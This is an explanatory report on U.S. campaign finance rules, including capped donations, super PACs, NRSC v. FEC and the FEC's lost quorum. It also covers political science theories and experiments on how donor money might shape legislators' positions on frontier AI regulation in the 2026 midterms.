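# Capped individual donations and industry super PACs: which money shapes legislators' positions on AI

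## The legal routes by which money reaches candidates

U.S. campaign finance law treats money given to a candidate differently from money spent on a candidate's behalf. In the 2025–2026 election cycle, a person could give a congressional candidate no more than $3,500 per election. The same person could give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Campaign lawyers call the capped donations to candidates hard money. Outside money is what super PACs and other groups outside the campaigns and parties spend.

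Both kinds of money played a large part in the 2026 midterm elections, in which AI companies, their investors and employees, and donors who favor binding safety rules for advanced AI all tried to shape the next Congress. Neither kind came from only one camp, since safety-aligned groups ran their own super PACs and many of the people who made capped donations work for AI companies. The legal difference may still affect whose views on AI policy reach legislators, because a member of Congress has a very different relationship with a few hundred people who give $3,500 each than with one investor who writes a $10 million check to a super PAC.

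### Contribution limits and disclosure

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the limits and adjusts some of them for inflation every two years. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits* page, the $3,500 limit applies separately to each election. A donor can therefore give a candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election, plus another $3,500 for a runoff or special election. Donors can give the whole $7,000 before the primary, but a candidate who loses the primary has 60 days to refund the general-election half or have the donor reassign it. In a district so lopsided that the primary decides who goes to Congress, a candidate can use only $3,500 from each donor to win that primary.

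Other recipients have their own limits. A person may give up to $5,000 a year to a traditional PAC, a political action committee that pools capped donations and makes capped contributions to candidates, usually of up to $5,000 per election. A person may also give a combined $10,000 a year to a party's committees within one state, and $44,300 a year to the main account of each national party committee. Each major party has three national committees (one for the party as a whole, one for Senate races and one for House races). These committees also keep special accounts for such things as legal costs and headquarters buildings, and a person may give another $132,900 a year to each of these accounts.

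Federal law bars corporations and labor unions from giving their own funds to candidates or national parties. A company can sponsor a traditional PAC, but the PAC's contributions must be funded by people such as the company's executives, employees and shareholders. The company may give unlimited amounts of its own revenue to a super PAC. Federal contractors, however, including AI companies that sell to the government, may not contribute to super PACs, though their executives may still give their own money. The law firm Covington wrote in a June 2026 client alert that the contractor ban was open to constitutional challenge, and noted that some FEC commissioners and a federal district court had already questioned it.

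Campaigns and super PACs report their donors to the FEC, which publishes the reports. Once a person's gifts to a campaign pass $200 in an election cycle, the campaign must itemize them, listing the donor's name, address, occupation and employer and the date and amount of each gift. For donors who give less, the campaign may report only a total. Researchers can use the employer entries to count donations from an AI company's staff, but these counts can miss smaller donors.

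### Why giving and spending fall under different rules

The modern limits date from 1974, when Congress, after Watergate, capped contributions to candidates at $1,000 per election and also capped campaign spending. Justice Elena Kagan described one of the scandals behind the limits in her dissent in the Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al.* (2026). President Nixon's administration had decided against raising price supports for milk. Nixon then told his aides to tell dairy producers that he would announce an increase if they reaffirmed a $2 million pledge to his campaign. The producers agreed, Nixon announced the increase, and the money began to arrive.

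Two years later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions and struck down the caps on spending. Its reasoning still governs. Reaching a mass audience costs money, so a cap on spending limits how much people can say. A cap on contributions restricts donors' speech less, because they can still endorse the candidate, volunteer, or pay for a separate message. Contributions also carry a greater risk of corruption. A candidate can use a contribution for anything the campaign needs, while an advertisement designed without the candidate's advice may be useless or even hurt the campaign, so it is harder to trade for a favor. The justices also rejected the argument that spending caps would even out the influence of rich and poor, writing that restricting some voices to amplify others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment."

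*Buckley* left in place a ban on independent expenditures by corporations. An independent expenditure is spending that expressly supports or opposes a candidate, without coordination with any candidate or party. The Court lifted the ban by five votes to four in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The majority held that independent spending does not corrupt, even when a corporation pays for it. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington held that gifts to a group that only makes independent expenditures cannot corrupt either, so Congress may not cap them. Super PACs date from that ruling. It came from an appeals court rather than the Supreme Court, and voters in Maine have since tested it by capping such gifts in state elections.

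*McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014) removed the limit on a person's total donations to federal candidates, parties and traditional PACs, which had been $123,200 per two-year cycle. Only $48,600 of that could go to candidates, enough to give the maximum to nine of them. Chief Justice John Roberts, in the controlling opinion, saw no reason why a tenth gift of the same size should corrupt anyone if the first nine did not. He also read "corruption" narrowly, so that Congress may act to prevent an exchange of money for an official act, or the appearance of one, but not to stop donors from gaining a legislator's or senior aide's time and attention, known as access, or from using it to change a bill. The courts have set aside the question of whether capped donations or super PAC spending in fact brings access or shifts policy, and the evidence on it comes from political science.

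### Coordination and undisclosed donors

Individuals and outside groups may spend without limit to support a candidate only if they act independently of the campaign. FEC regulations treat spending as coordinated if the spender works with or consults the candidate on it, or if the candidate requested or suggested it. Coordinated spending counts as a contribution, so an individual's is subject to the $3,500 cap, and a super PAC, which may not contribute at all, breaks the law by coordinating. To decide whether an advertisement was coordinated, the FEC considers who paid for it, what it says, when it runs, and what contact the spender had with the campaign, including through a shared consultant. A super PAC may still read what a campaign has made public, so candidates post video footage and preferred messages on their websites for anyone to use. Independence is in practice a matter of degree,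 though Covington's lawyers point out that a group that doesn't coordinate can only make an educated guess about what would help most.

A super PAC must name its donors, but a donor may be an organization that keeps its own donors private. A 501(c)(4) group, for example, is a nonprofit that may do some election work if elections are not its main activity, and it need not publicly name most of its donors. If an investor gives $5 million to such a group for its general purposes, and the group later gives $5 million to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the group as the source and the investor's name appears nowhere. Federal law forbids giving in another person's name, so an investor who used the group purely as a conduit would be breaking the law, but it would take an investigation to find out. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, a December 2026 statement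 from the political reform organization Issue One, Michael Beckel complained that wealthy interests can spend millions through such groups while voters never learn who they are. He asked Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before Election Day.

### *NRSC v. FEC*

Until June 30, 2026, political parties could spend any amount independently, but Congress capped what they spent in coordination with their own candidates. In 2026 the cap for a national party was $65,300 for most House candidates and between $130,600 and $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate, depending on the state's population. The Supreme Court struck down these caps by six votes to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*. Two Republican committees had sued in 2022 together with JD Vance, then running for the Senate, and Representative Steve Chabot. By the time the case reached the Supreme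 Court, the Trump administration agreed with the plaintiffs, so the Democratic Party's committees and a court-appointed lawyer defended the statute.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court majority, started from *McCutcheon*. Congress may not limit political money in order to reduce the total, to level the field, or to curb donors' influence in general. The one serious defense left was circumvention. A donor who has already given a candidate $7,000 could give a far larger sum to the party, and the party could then spend it as the candidate wished. Kavanaugh held that three other rules already guard against this:

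- The cap on gifts to candidates remains.
- Earmarking rules count a gift to a party as a gift to the candidate if the donor directs it there.
- Disclosure lets anyone see who gave to the party and what the party spent.

He added that most states let parties coordinate more or less freely and that no evidence of corruption through such coordination had emerged there. He also thought the caps had weakened parties relative to outside groups. In the 2024 cycle, PACs raised more than $15.7 billion and parties $2.7 billion, although the PAC figure includes traditional PACs as well as super PACs. The decision overruled *Colorado II*, a 2001 case in which the Court had upheld the same caps.

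Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered by describing how a joint fundraising committee collects a single check and divides it among a candidate and several party committees. A donor can lawfully write that check for $551,300: $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each of 50 state parties. Most state parties quickly transfer their shares to the national party, sometimes on the same day. The national party can now spend the pooled money on anything the candidate's campaign needs, including rent and catering. In one instance from the case record, a campaign produced an advertisement by itself and sent the invoice to the party, which replied, "Received. Will process." Kagan argued that earmarking rules do not cover this arrangement because the donor never gives an instruction.

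Kavanaugh responded that a donor's hope or expectation is not a corrupt exchange, and that an actual agreement to steer the money would violate the earmarking rules. Both sides accepted that Congress may stop people from evading the $7,000 limit, so much of their disagreement was about how money moves. Kagan had the better evidence on that question. *McCutcheon* had dismissed a $500,000 check of this kind as unrealistic, but by 2024 both presidential candidates had joint committees on that scale, with donors who gave the maximum. The majority's best fact is the clean record in the states, which is harder to weigh because secret bargains are hard to detect.

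The ruling did not change the limits on what individuals may give to candidates and parties. A party may pay a candidate's bills without limit, but its direct contributions are still capped at $5,000 per election, with a higher cap for Senate candidates. Kavanaugh stated in a footnote that the decision does not address coordination by outside groups, so super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates. The ruling also did little for candidates in 2026 primaries, because coordinated party spending supports candidates in general elections, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026).

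A large donation to a party is now worth more to a particular candidate. Covington expected major donors to come under more pressure to give the maximum to parties and joint committees. Advertising prices could add to the effect. Broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates, while super PACs pay much more. Recent guidance from the Federal Communications Commission extended the low rates to coordinated party advertisements, but the government's own lawyers had taken the opposite view in the case, so it remains unsettled whether those advertisements qualify. A memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits*, advised campaigns to save their own money and let the committee pay for things such as polling and data modeling.

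Even so, lawyers at Skadden expected super PACs to stay popular. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues observed in *NRSC v. FEC* that a party cannot accept unlimited sums or corporate money. A rich AI executive who wants to help one candidate now has good reason to give to the party, but an AI company that wants to spend its own revenue still has to use super PACs and nonprofits.

### What one donor can give

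The caps apply to each recipient, and since *McCutcheon* no federal law adds up a donor's gifts across recipients. A person with ample savings who gave the maximum in the 2025–2026 cycle could lawfully give these amounts:

| Recipient | Limit | Total over the two years |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, primary and general | $3,500 per election | $7,000 |
| Thirty candidates, primary and general | $3,500 per election each | $210,000 |
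| One national party committee, main account | $44,300 per year | $88,600 |
| All three national committees of one party, main accounts | $44,300 per year each | $265,800 |
| A super PAC | None | Any amount |

The donor could also use the joint check that Kagan described. Her figure of $551,300 covers a single year. The party limits renew each January, so a donor could give $1,095,600 across 2025 and 2026, only $7,000 of it to the candidate's own campaign.

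The cap on donations limits how much one person can give to one candidate but hardly limits how many candidates that person can support. Giving the full $7,000 to a candidate in each of the 435 House districts would cost $3,045,000. Someone who wants to put that much into a single race has to give most of it to a super PAC or pay for independent spending directly. It takes 1,429 people giving $7,000 each to match one $10 million gift to a super PAC, which is why people who want capped donations to matter in a race spend so much effort recruiting other donors.

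### Enforcement during the midterms

Kavanaugh's argument relied on earmarking rules, but when he wrote, the FEC, which enforces them, lacked the four members it needs to open an investigation, penalize a violation or issue an advisory opinion. It had lost its quorum in the spring of 2025 and still had only two members on the morning of December 7, 2026. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, according to Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*. Their confirmation looked likely and would restore the quorum. President Trump had chosen them in February, but the nominations stalled through most of the campaign, and the Senate Rules Committee did not advance them until December 1, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*.

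More than 300 enforcement matters piled up in the meantime, and roughly a third of them were close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The rules stayed in force. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC's loss of a quorum does not affect criminal enforcement by the Justice Department, and the statute allows private lawsuits in some cases where the FEC fails to act. FEC staff kept publishing reports and flagging excessive contributions, so there is a public record of who gave what in 2026. But throughout the campaign, the commission could not rule on any complaint about coordination or hidden donors.

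### What is in dispute in AI policy

Much of the AI money in these elections concerned who should write binding rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and how strict those rules should be. California and New York acted before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

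New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. One of the act's sponsors, state legislator Alex Bores, ran for Congress in 2026.

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would undo state AI laws of this kind. Supporters, many of them AI companies and investors, argue that developers need one national standard instead of fifty. Opponents, including safety-aligned groups, fear that Congress would replace the country's only binding safety rules with something weaker or with nothing. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but half a year later they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to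 block state AI regulations* (2026). The industry turned its attention to Congress because a warning does not void a state law.

Several federal proposals would trade limits on state AI laws for federal safety rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

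By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Lawmakers had also grown more willing to regulate, though McDaniel (2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*) saw no quick path to a law. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that, at the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election dealt with electricity costs. Preemption and federal safety rules were still undecided when voters elected a new Congress in November.

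## Theories of how campaign money could change what legislators do

The Supreme Court lets Congress act against one kind of influence, the exchange of money for an official act. Economists and political scientists have studied three others. Donors may gain access to legislators who already agree with them and help those legislators get more done. They may change who wins elections. They may also frighten sitting legislators with the prospect of money spent against them. All four can operate at once, but they imply different things about where donors would spend and how much a $3,500 cap matters.

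### Exchange for policy

The best-known account of exchange comes from research on tariffs. *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1994) describes industries bidding for protection from imports. Each industry tells the government how much it would contribute under each possible trade policy. Politicians then choose the policy that gives them the best combination of contributions and voter welfare.

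The same economists added an election in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (1994). Some voters know the parties' policies and vote on them, while others know little and respond to campaign spending. A party that adopts an unpopular policy for a donor loses informed voters, and it uses the donor's money to win over uninformed ones. The least a donor must pay for a policy *p* is therefore:

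C = [(1 − α)f ÷ αh] × [W(p*) − W(p)]

Here α is the share of voters who are uninformed, and h measures how strongly those voters respond to campaign spending. W is the average welfare of informed voters, p* is the policy they like best, and f measures how readily they switch parties over policy. Suppose a tax break would lose a party 2,000 informed votes, and each $100 of advertising wins one uninformed vote. A $200,000 contribution would offset the loss, so that is the price of the tax break, even if it is worth $50 million to the donor. The price depends on how many votes the policy would lose the politician, and it falls when few voters are paying attention. In the model, the party more likely to win gets more money and concedes more to donors on policy, because its promises are more likely to become law.

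A trade of this kind is hard to enforce because no court would uphold it and each side gains by breaking its word once the other has delivered. Grossman and Helpman assume that everyone keeps their promises, and suggest that repeated dealings could explain why. Song (2008), a later paper also with the main title *Protection for Sale*, objected that the tariff model gives lobby groups full control of the agenda and leaves out the legislative process.

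The evidence for the tariff model is mixed. *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation* found that U.S. trade protection in 1983 fit the model's basic predictions. But Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, cite Goldberg and Maggi's estimate that policymakers would give up $98 in contributions to avoid costing society $1. Politicians who cared that little about donations would change very few policies in exchange for them. Serlin and You (2026) wrote that the exchange framework still dominates research on trade lobbying even though it conflicts with much of what researchers know about how lobbyists work.

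If exchange is common, a cap should weaken it. Twenty-nine donors giving $7,000 each would have to act together to pay the $200,000 in the example. A super PAC could pay the full amount by itself, though its advertisements are worth less to the candidate than cash.

### Access and help for allies

Interest groups give most to, and lobby most, the legislators who already agree with them, whereas a donor who wanted to buy votes should concentrate on undecided legislators. Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, proposed that donors give to get more effort from their allies. Using data from three House committees, they found that money affected how involved members became in committee work, although earlier research had found little evidence that it changed floor votes.

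Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, offered a different explanation for the extra effort. Legislators have to work to influence policy, but they care about many issues and lack the time and staff to pursue them all. Lobbyists specialize in one or two issues, so they can supply research, draft language and intelligence about how colleagues will vote to legislators who share their goals. This help lets those legislators do more without changing their preferences.

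Suppose a lobbyist brings a sympathetic member a good idea for an amendment. The member tells an aide to drop other work and help the lobbyist develop it. The amendment advances, and a lower-priority issue gets less attention. Hall and Deardorff compare the lobbyist's help to a matching grant, because the office has to put in its own time to use it. The help would be wasted on an opponent. The lobbyist gains most from helping allies who care a great deal about the issue and allies with the power to move a bill, such as committee leaders.

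This theory explains why donations can be small. Hall and Deardorff note that the median PAC contribution was well under $1,000, and that one study of the 1985 farm bill implied that farm groups were buying votes for about $180 each. They doubt that anyone sells votes so cheaply. They suspect that a modest gift confirms to a legislator that the group is on the same side, and makes the legislator's office more likely to return the group's call. The group then uses the call to offer help. Under this theory, legislators also have reason to meet public interest groups that give no money but have useful expertise.

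Lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, which Hall and Deardorff expect when a legislator has weak views on an issue, a public vote is coming, and the outcome is in doubt. These conditions rarely occur at the same time. Hardly any AI bills were close to passing before the 2026 election, so if Hall and Deardorff are right, most influence on AI policy that year would have come through drafting bills. Donors may also have sought access to people other than the members who wrote the bills. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016) argued in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* that groups that value committees should also want access to the people who decide which members sit on them.

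A $3,500 donation is large enough to do what this theory requires. Going from $3,500 to $10 million through a super PAC should bring little further access, though the money might do other things. A company with millions to spend could do better by hiring lobbyists. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave candidates through PACs, according to Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*

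A legislator who accepts help on a bill she already supports has done nothing wrong, and her conduct is not corruption as the Supreme Court defines it. Hall and Deardorff still thought the result unfair, because legislators end up working hardest for the allies who can afford lobbyists.

### Changing who wins

A donor who cannot change a legislator's mind can try to replace the legislator. Grossman and Helpman call this the electoral motive, as opposed to the influence motive, which is to give money in exchange for policy. In their model, a group gives a party more than the price of a policy only if that party is already more popular and the parties' positions on the group's issue differ enough to justify the extra money.

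Replacing a member can greatly change how a district's representative votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that in House voting records from 1978 to 1994, switching a district from a Democrat to a Republican raised its representative's Chamber of Commerce score by more than 30 points out of 100, while large changes in donations moved the score by a few points at most. But elections are hard to swing. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite estimates that another $100,000 shifted the vote in a typical House race by no more than about one percentage point. And if a group does help elect a sympathetic member, every other company in its industry benefits without paying.

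A donor with an electoral motive should put money into close races. Both parties contain supporters and opponents of new AI rules, so many of those races should be primaries, where a donor can choose between two Democrats or two Republicans. A campaign can do more with a dollar than a super PAC can, but a super PAC can make up the difference by spending more, especially in a primary where the candidates have little money of their own.

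### Why there is so little money in politics

If money can buy policies or choose the people who make them, donors ought to spend far more than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when campaigns spent about $200 million and the government's decisions affected hundreds of billions. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same gap for 2000, when candidates, parties and other organizations spent $3 billion on national elections and the federal government spent $2 trillion.

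The sugar industry is a common example. By one estimate, $192,000 in donations saved the federal sugar program in a 1985 vote, and the program was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. If donations brought such returns, companies would be eager to donate. Yet 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the legal maximum.

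Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, much like giving to charity. People donate because they care about a cause, enjoy politics, or a friend asks them to. About 21 million Americans gave in the 2000 election, and the average gift was $115, too little to buy a private benefit. Even the 94 top executives studied at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay. In races for governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending per person rose roughly in proportion to personal income, but the size of the state government's budget made no difference after accounting for income. Bigger budgets should have attracted more money if donors were investing in government favors. The researchers argued that candidates who can raise money from millions of people don't need to bargain with any one interest group.

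This theory explains where most campaign money came from in 2000 but not what the largest donors wanted. Super PACs did not exist yet, and PACs spent only about $20 million on independent expenditures that year. A donor who gives $10 million today contributes the same amount as 87,000 people giving $115 each, and can direct all of it at one race. Ansolabehere and colleagues accepted that economic interest groups usually behave like investors.

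Donors might also gain influence with little money for several reasons. Under the exchange model, a donor only has to compensate a politician for the political damage of supporting a policy, which may be very small if nobody organizes against it. A small gift may be enough to show allies that the donor shares their goals. A company without a PAC may be relying on its competitors to donate. Chamon and Kaplan proposed another explanation, which is that groups get much of their influence from money they never spend.

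### Threats

In most models of campaign giving, a group offers a candidate money in return for support. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the group also threatens to fund the candidate's opponent if the candidate refuses. Suppose a group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and would otherwise give the opponent $10,000. The stronger candidate gains $2,000 and keeps $10,000 from going to the opponent, so the group gets as much support as a $12,000 gift would have bought. The group can also threaten to raise its gift to the stronger candidate from $2,000 to $10,000 if the weaker candidate refuses to support it, so it gets $8,000 worth of support from the weaker candidate without paying him. The public record shows only the $2,000 contribution.

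A group can threaten many legislators at once with the same reserve, because it keeps the money as long as they comply. Chamon and Kaplan illustrated this with the sugar industry's 17 PACs, which gave House candidates about $1.2 million in the 1998 cycle. Eleven of the PACs had at least $10,000 left over, the most a PAC could give one candidate. Together, those eleven could have threatened every House winner with a $110,000 gift to the opponent. Across 435 districts, the threatened gifts would have totaled about $48 million, about 40 times what the 17 PACs actually gave.

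A legislator facing such a threat has to weigh the value of voting freely against the expected cost of an attack. She should defy the group if:

value of the vote > chance of an attack × added risk of losing the seat × value of the seat

Suppose a legislator values her seat at 100 points, and an attack would raise her risk of losing it by 8 percentage points. Her expected loss from an attack is then 8 points. If she thinks defiance brings an attack half the time, her expected loss from defiance is 4 points. She will vote as she wishes only if doing so is worth more than 4 points to her.

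Among 100 such legislators, the value of the vote might range evenly from 0 to 10 points. If they at first put the chance of an attack at 10 percent, the expected loss from defying the group is 0.8 points, and 8 of them give in. The group then spends $10 million to defeat one member who defied it, and the others raise their estimate to 50 percent. The expected loss rises to 4 points, and 40 give in. The group has spent nothing on any of those 40, so comparing their campaign finance records with those of the other 60 would show no difference.

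Chamon and Kaplan assume that legislators believe an interest group's threats to spend against them. But spending after a vote cannot change that vote, so a group needs another reason to carry out its threats. Its reason is to influence how other legislators vote later. A group that expects to lobby Congress for many years can therefore justify an expensive attack early on and spend little afterwards. Many observers interpreted the 2024 campaign by Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, this way.

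A failed attack can weaken the group's threat. If the target wins easily, other legislators may decide that an attack adds only 3 points to the risk of losing instead of 8. With the chance of an attack still at 50 percent, the expected added risk from defying the group drops from 4 points to 1.5, and 15 legislators give in instead of 40. The threat could weaken further if the attack brings the target attention and donations. But a failed attack also shows that the group is willing to spend, so legislators may come to see an attack as more likely but less harmful. A single race is also weak evidence, because most incumbents in safe seats would survive an attack even if it raised their risk of losing by 8 points.

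Chamon and Kaplan model only one group, but a rival could promise to defend legislators who resist the first group, which would lower their added risk of losing. It could also threaten those who comply. If the two groups' threats are equally strong and believable, they cancel out, and the legislator is free to vote as she prefers.

Chamon and Kaplan's data on House races from 1984 to 1990 are consistent with their threat model. They separated PACs that gave to both parties, such as industry groups, from those that gave mostly to one. The industry groups almost never funded both candidates in the same race. Even when the winner got no more than 51 percent of the vote, only 7.4 percent of their money went to funding both candidates, although a standard exchange model predicts an even split in very close races. These groups also gave more to candidates who won easily than to candidates in close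 races, as the threat model predicts. A group seeking access would do the same, because it wants to know whoever will hold the seat, so this pattern fits both theories.

Direct evidence of threats is harder to get, as Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge. Their main example is tobacco. After Democrats backed laws and lawsuits against the industry, the Democratic share of tobacco PAC money fell from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, while total tobacco PAC money grew almost fourfold. The industry may have been punishing Democrats, or it may simply have preferred to elect Republicans.

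In this model, a cap weakens threats as well as gifts. A PAC that can give an opponent only $10,000 cannot credibly threaten to spend the $10 million in its account, but a super PAC can. Chamon and Kaplan predicted that *Citizens United* and the super PAC ruling that followed would increase the influence of interest groups, although the largest groups might spend less because their threats would be enough. Capped donors can also make threats if someone organizes them. For example, a membership organization such as the National Rifle Association can direct many individual gifts to an opponent.

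### Recruiting donors

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in an industry benefits from a favorable law, including those who paid nothing to get it, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A super PAC can avoid this problem by finding one person who is willing to pay for everything. A campaign that relies on capped donations has to solve it many times over:

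| How the money arrives | Donors needed to raise $7 million |
|---|---|
| A single gift to a super PAC | 1 |
| Gifts of $7,000 to a candidate (primary and general) | 1,000 |
| Gifts of $3,500 to a candidate (primary only) | 2,000 |
| Gifts of $115, the average in 2000 | About 60,900 |
| Gifts of $25 | 280,000 |

If $7 million would raise the chance of a policy passing by five percentage points, and each dollar contributed equally, a $7,000 gift would add 0.005 points. A donor who cared only about money would make that gift only if the policy were worth at least $140 million to him personally. The threshold is the same for a donor who gives the full $7 million. A major investor in an AI company may well have that much at stake, but very few of its engineers do. The cap therefore limits how much the people who stand to profit most can give, so the campaign has to recruit others who have some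 reason to give besides profit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues count donations as consumption when people give for reasons such as conviction or being asked by a friend or colleague. People who work together or belong to the same community are easier to ask. A cap thus favors a cause with a few thousand well-off supporters who know one another. If 1,000 of them give the maximum, they can raise $7 million for one candidate, while ten billionaires can give that candidate only $70,000. Without a cap, the billionaires can easily give more than the 1,000 supporters.

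A cause whose supporters are numerous but poor does badly whether or not donations are capped. It needs 280 people who can spare $25 to match each opponent who gives $7,000. A cap keeps a billionaire from outspending it, but a thousand lawyers or software engineers still can. Under current federal law, the very rich can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, and the moderately well-off can give capped donations directly to candidates.

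### What to look for

If these theories are right, each should leave its own traces in donation records and in legislators' conduct.

| Theory | Who should get the money | What should change | How the cap should matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Undecided legislators and likely winners | Votes and the content of bills, around the time money arrives | Larger offers should move more votes, so unlimited money should be more powerful |
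| Access and help for allies | Legislators who already agree, especially committee leaders | Meetings, drafting and committee work, with few votes changed | Capped gifts should be enough, and super PAC money should add little access |
| Selection | Like-minded candidates in close general elections and primaries | Who holds the seat, while members who stay keep their positions | A super PAC can put far more of one donor's money into a race |
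| Threat | Opponents of a few members who defied the group | The conduct of members nobody has attacked, with more compliance after a successful attack and less after a clear failure | Unlimited money should be much more frightening, unless capped donors organize |
| Consumption | Candidates whom donors admire or whose friends ask for help | Giving should rise with donors' incomes and interest in politics, with little effect on policy | A cap should limit the largest gifts without much change in policy |

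## Experiments on whether donors get meetings with legislators

Counting meetings cannot show whether donations get donors meetings they would otherwise be refused. Donors tend to give to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if offices ignored their money. The count could also hide a real effect if donors give mostly to legislators whose support is in doubt, because the money might only get them as many meetings with those legislators as they get with friendlier ones who received nothing. An experiment avoids both problems by randomizing which offices learn that a visitor is a donor.

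### Meeting requests from CREDO Action

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, reported the first randomized field experiment on whether donors get meetings with legislators, using real meeting requests to congressional offices. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy organization with about 3.5 million members, which wanted Congress to pass a bill to ban a chemical. The sample was the offices of every House member of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, except one that the researchers dropped after a misaddressed email, leaving 191. The paper does not name the party, but it was presumably the Democrats, since the emails described the attendees as part of the member's "base."

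In each district, CREDO recruited about a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns, and warned them that it might tell the legislator's office they were donors. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar traits, such as ideology, environmental voting record and years in Congress, and randomly picked one office from each group. Those 64 offices received an email asking for a meeting with "local campaign donors." The other 127 received the same email, but with the words "local constituents" instead. Both versions asked for 30 minutes with the member of Congress or, if that wasn't possible, with an aide.

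The attendees were donors in both cases, so the offices differed only in whether they knew this. The emails did not say how much anyone had given, or to whom. CREDO sent one reminder, answered questions from a script, and treated three weeks of silence as a refusal. Before seeing any results, the researchers ranked congressional staff by seniority.

| Most senior person offered (this rank or higher) | Constituents (127 offices) | Donors (64 offices) | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | p-value |
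|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 5 (−2 to 13) | .07 |
| Chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 10 (2 to 19) | .006 |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% | 13 (3 to 24) | .005 |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 30.7% | 37.5% | 7 (−8 to 21) | .17 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 5 (−10 to 20) | .26 |

The p-values come from Kalla and Broockman. Each is the probability of a gap at least that large if the word "donors" made no difference. They appear to cover only gaps in the donors' favor, so a test that allowed for gaps in either direction would roughly double them. The approximate intervals come from a standard formula applied to the counts.

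The main result, in the third row, is that donors met the member or a senior aide in 18.8 percent of offices, while constituents did so in 5.5 percent. The paper therefore states that senior policymakers made themselves available to donors three to four times as often. These percentages come from only 12 of 64 offices for donors and 7 of 127 for constituents, so the data are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 8. The evidence about members themselves is even weaker, because only five met donors and three met constituents.

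Calling the attendees donors had little clear effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting. It mostly changed who the office sent, which matters because the junior district staff who met many of the groups rarely work on policy.

An office might favor donors for several reasons, and the experiment cannot separate them. The member may hope for a first donation, or want to keep the money from going to an opponent. Staff may assume that donors know more about the issue or care more about it. They may also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that CREDO itself cared more about this bill. In an interview in the Sunlight Foundation's *Does money buy access in Washington?* (2014), Kalla and Broockman said they checked whether members who raised more money or held more competitive seats favored donors more. They found no difference, but with so few offices they could have detected only a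 large one.

The experiment covered one liberal group, one party's members and one bill, over one summer. A company seeking a meeting with a skeptical legislator might get a different response. Because every attendee lived nearby, the experiment could not show whether a donor from another state would get the same access.

### Experiments with congressional staffers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Foot in the Door*, Chin, Bond and Geva (2000) asked 69 congressional staffers to take part in a simulated scheduling exercise in Washington in the fall of 1996. The researchers varied whether a meeting request came from a constituent and whether it was associated with a PAC. Staffers were significantly more likely to grant requests from constituents, but a PAC connection made no significant difference.

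When Kalla and Broockman first released their results, the political scientist Jennifer Victor objected that they contradicted this published work and pointed out that the experiment had not yet gone through peer review. The Dish's *Can Money Buy A Congressman's Love?* (2014) quoted her objection. The experiment later went through peer review, but the disagreement remained.

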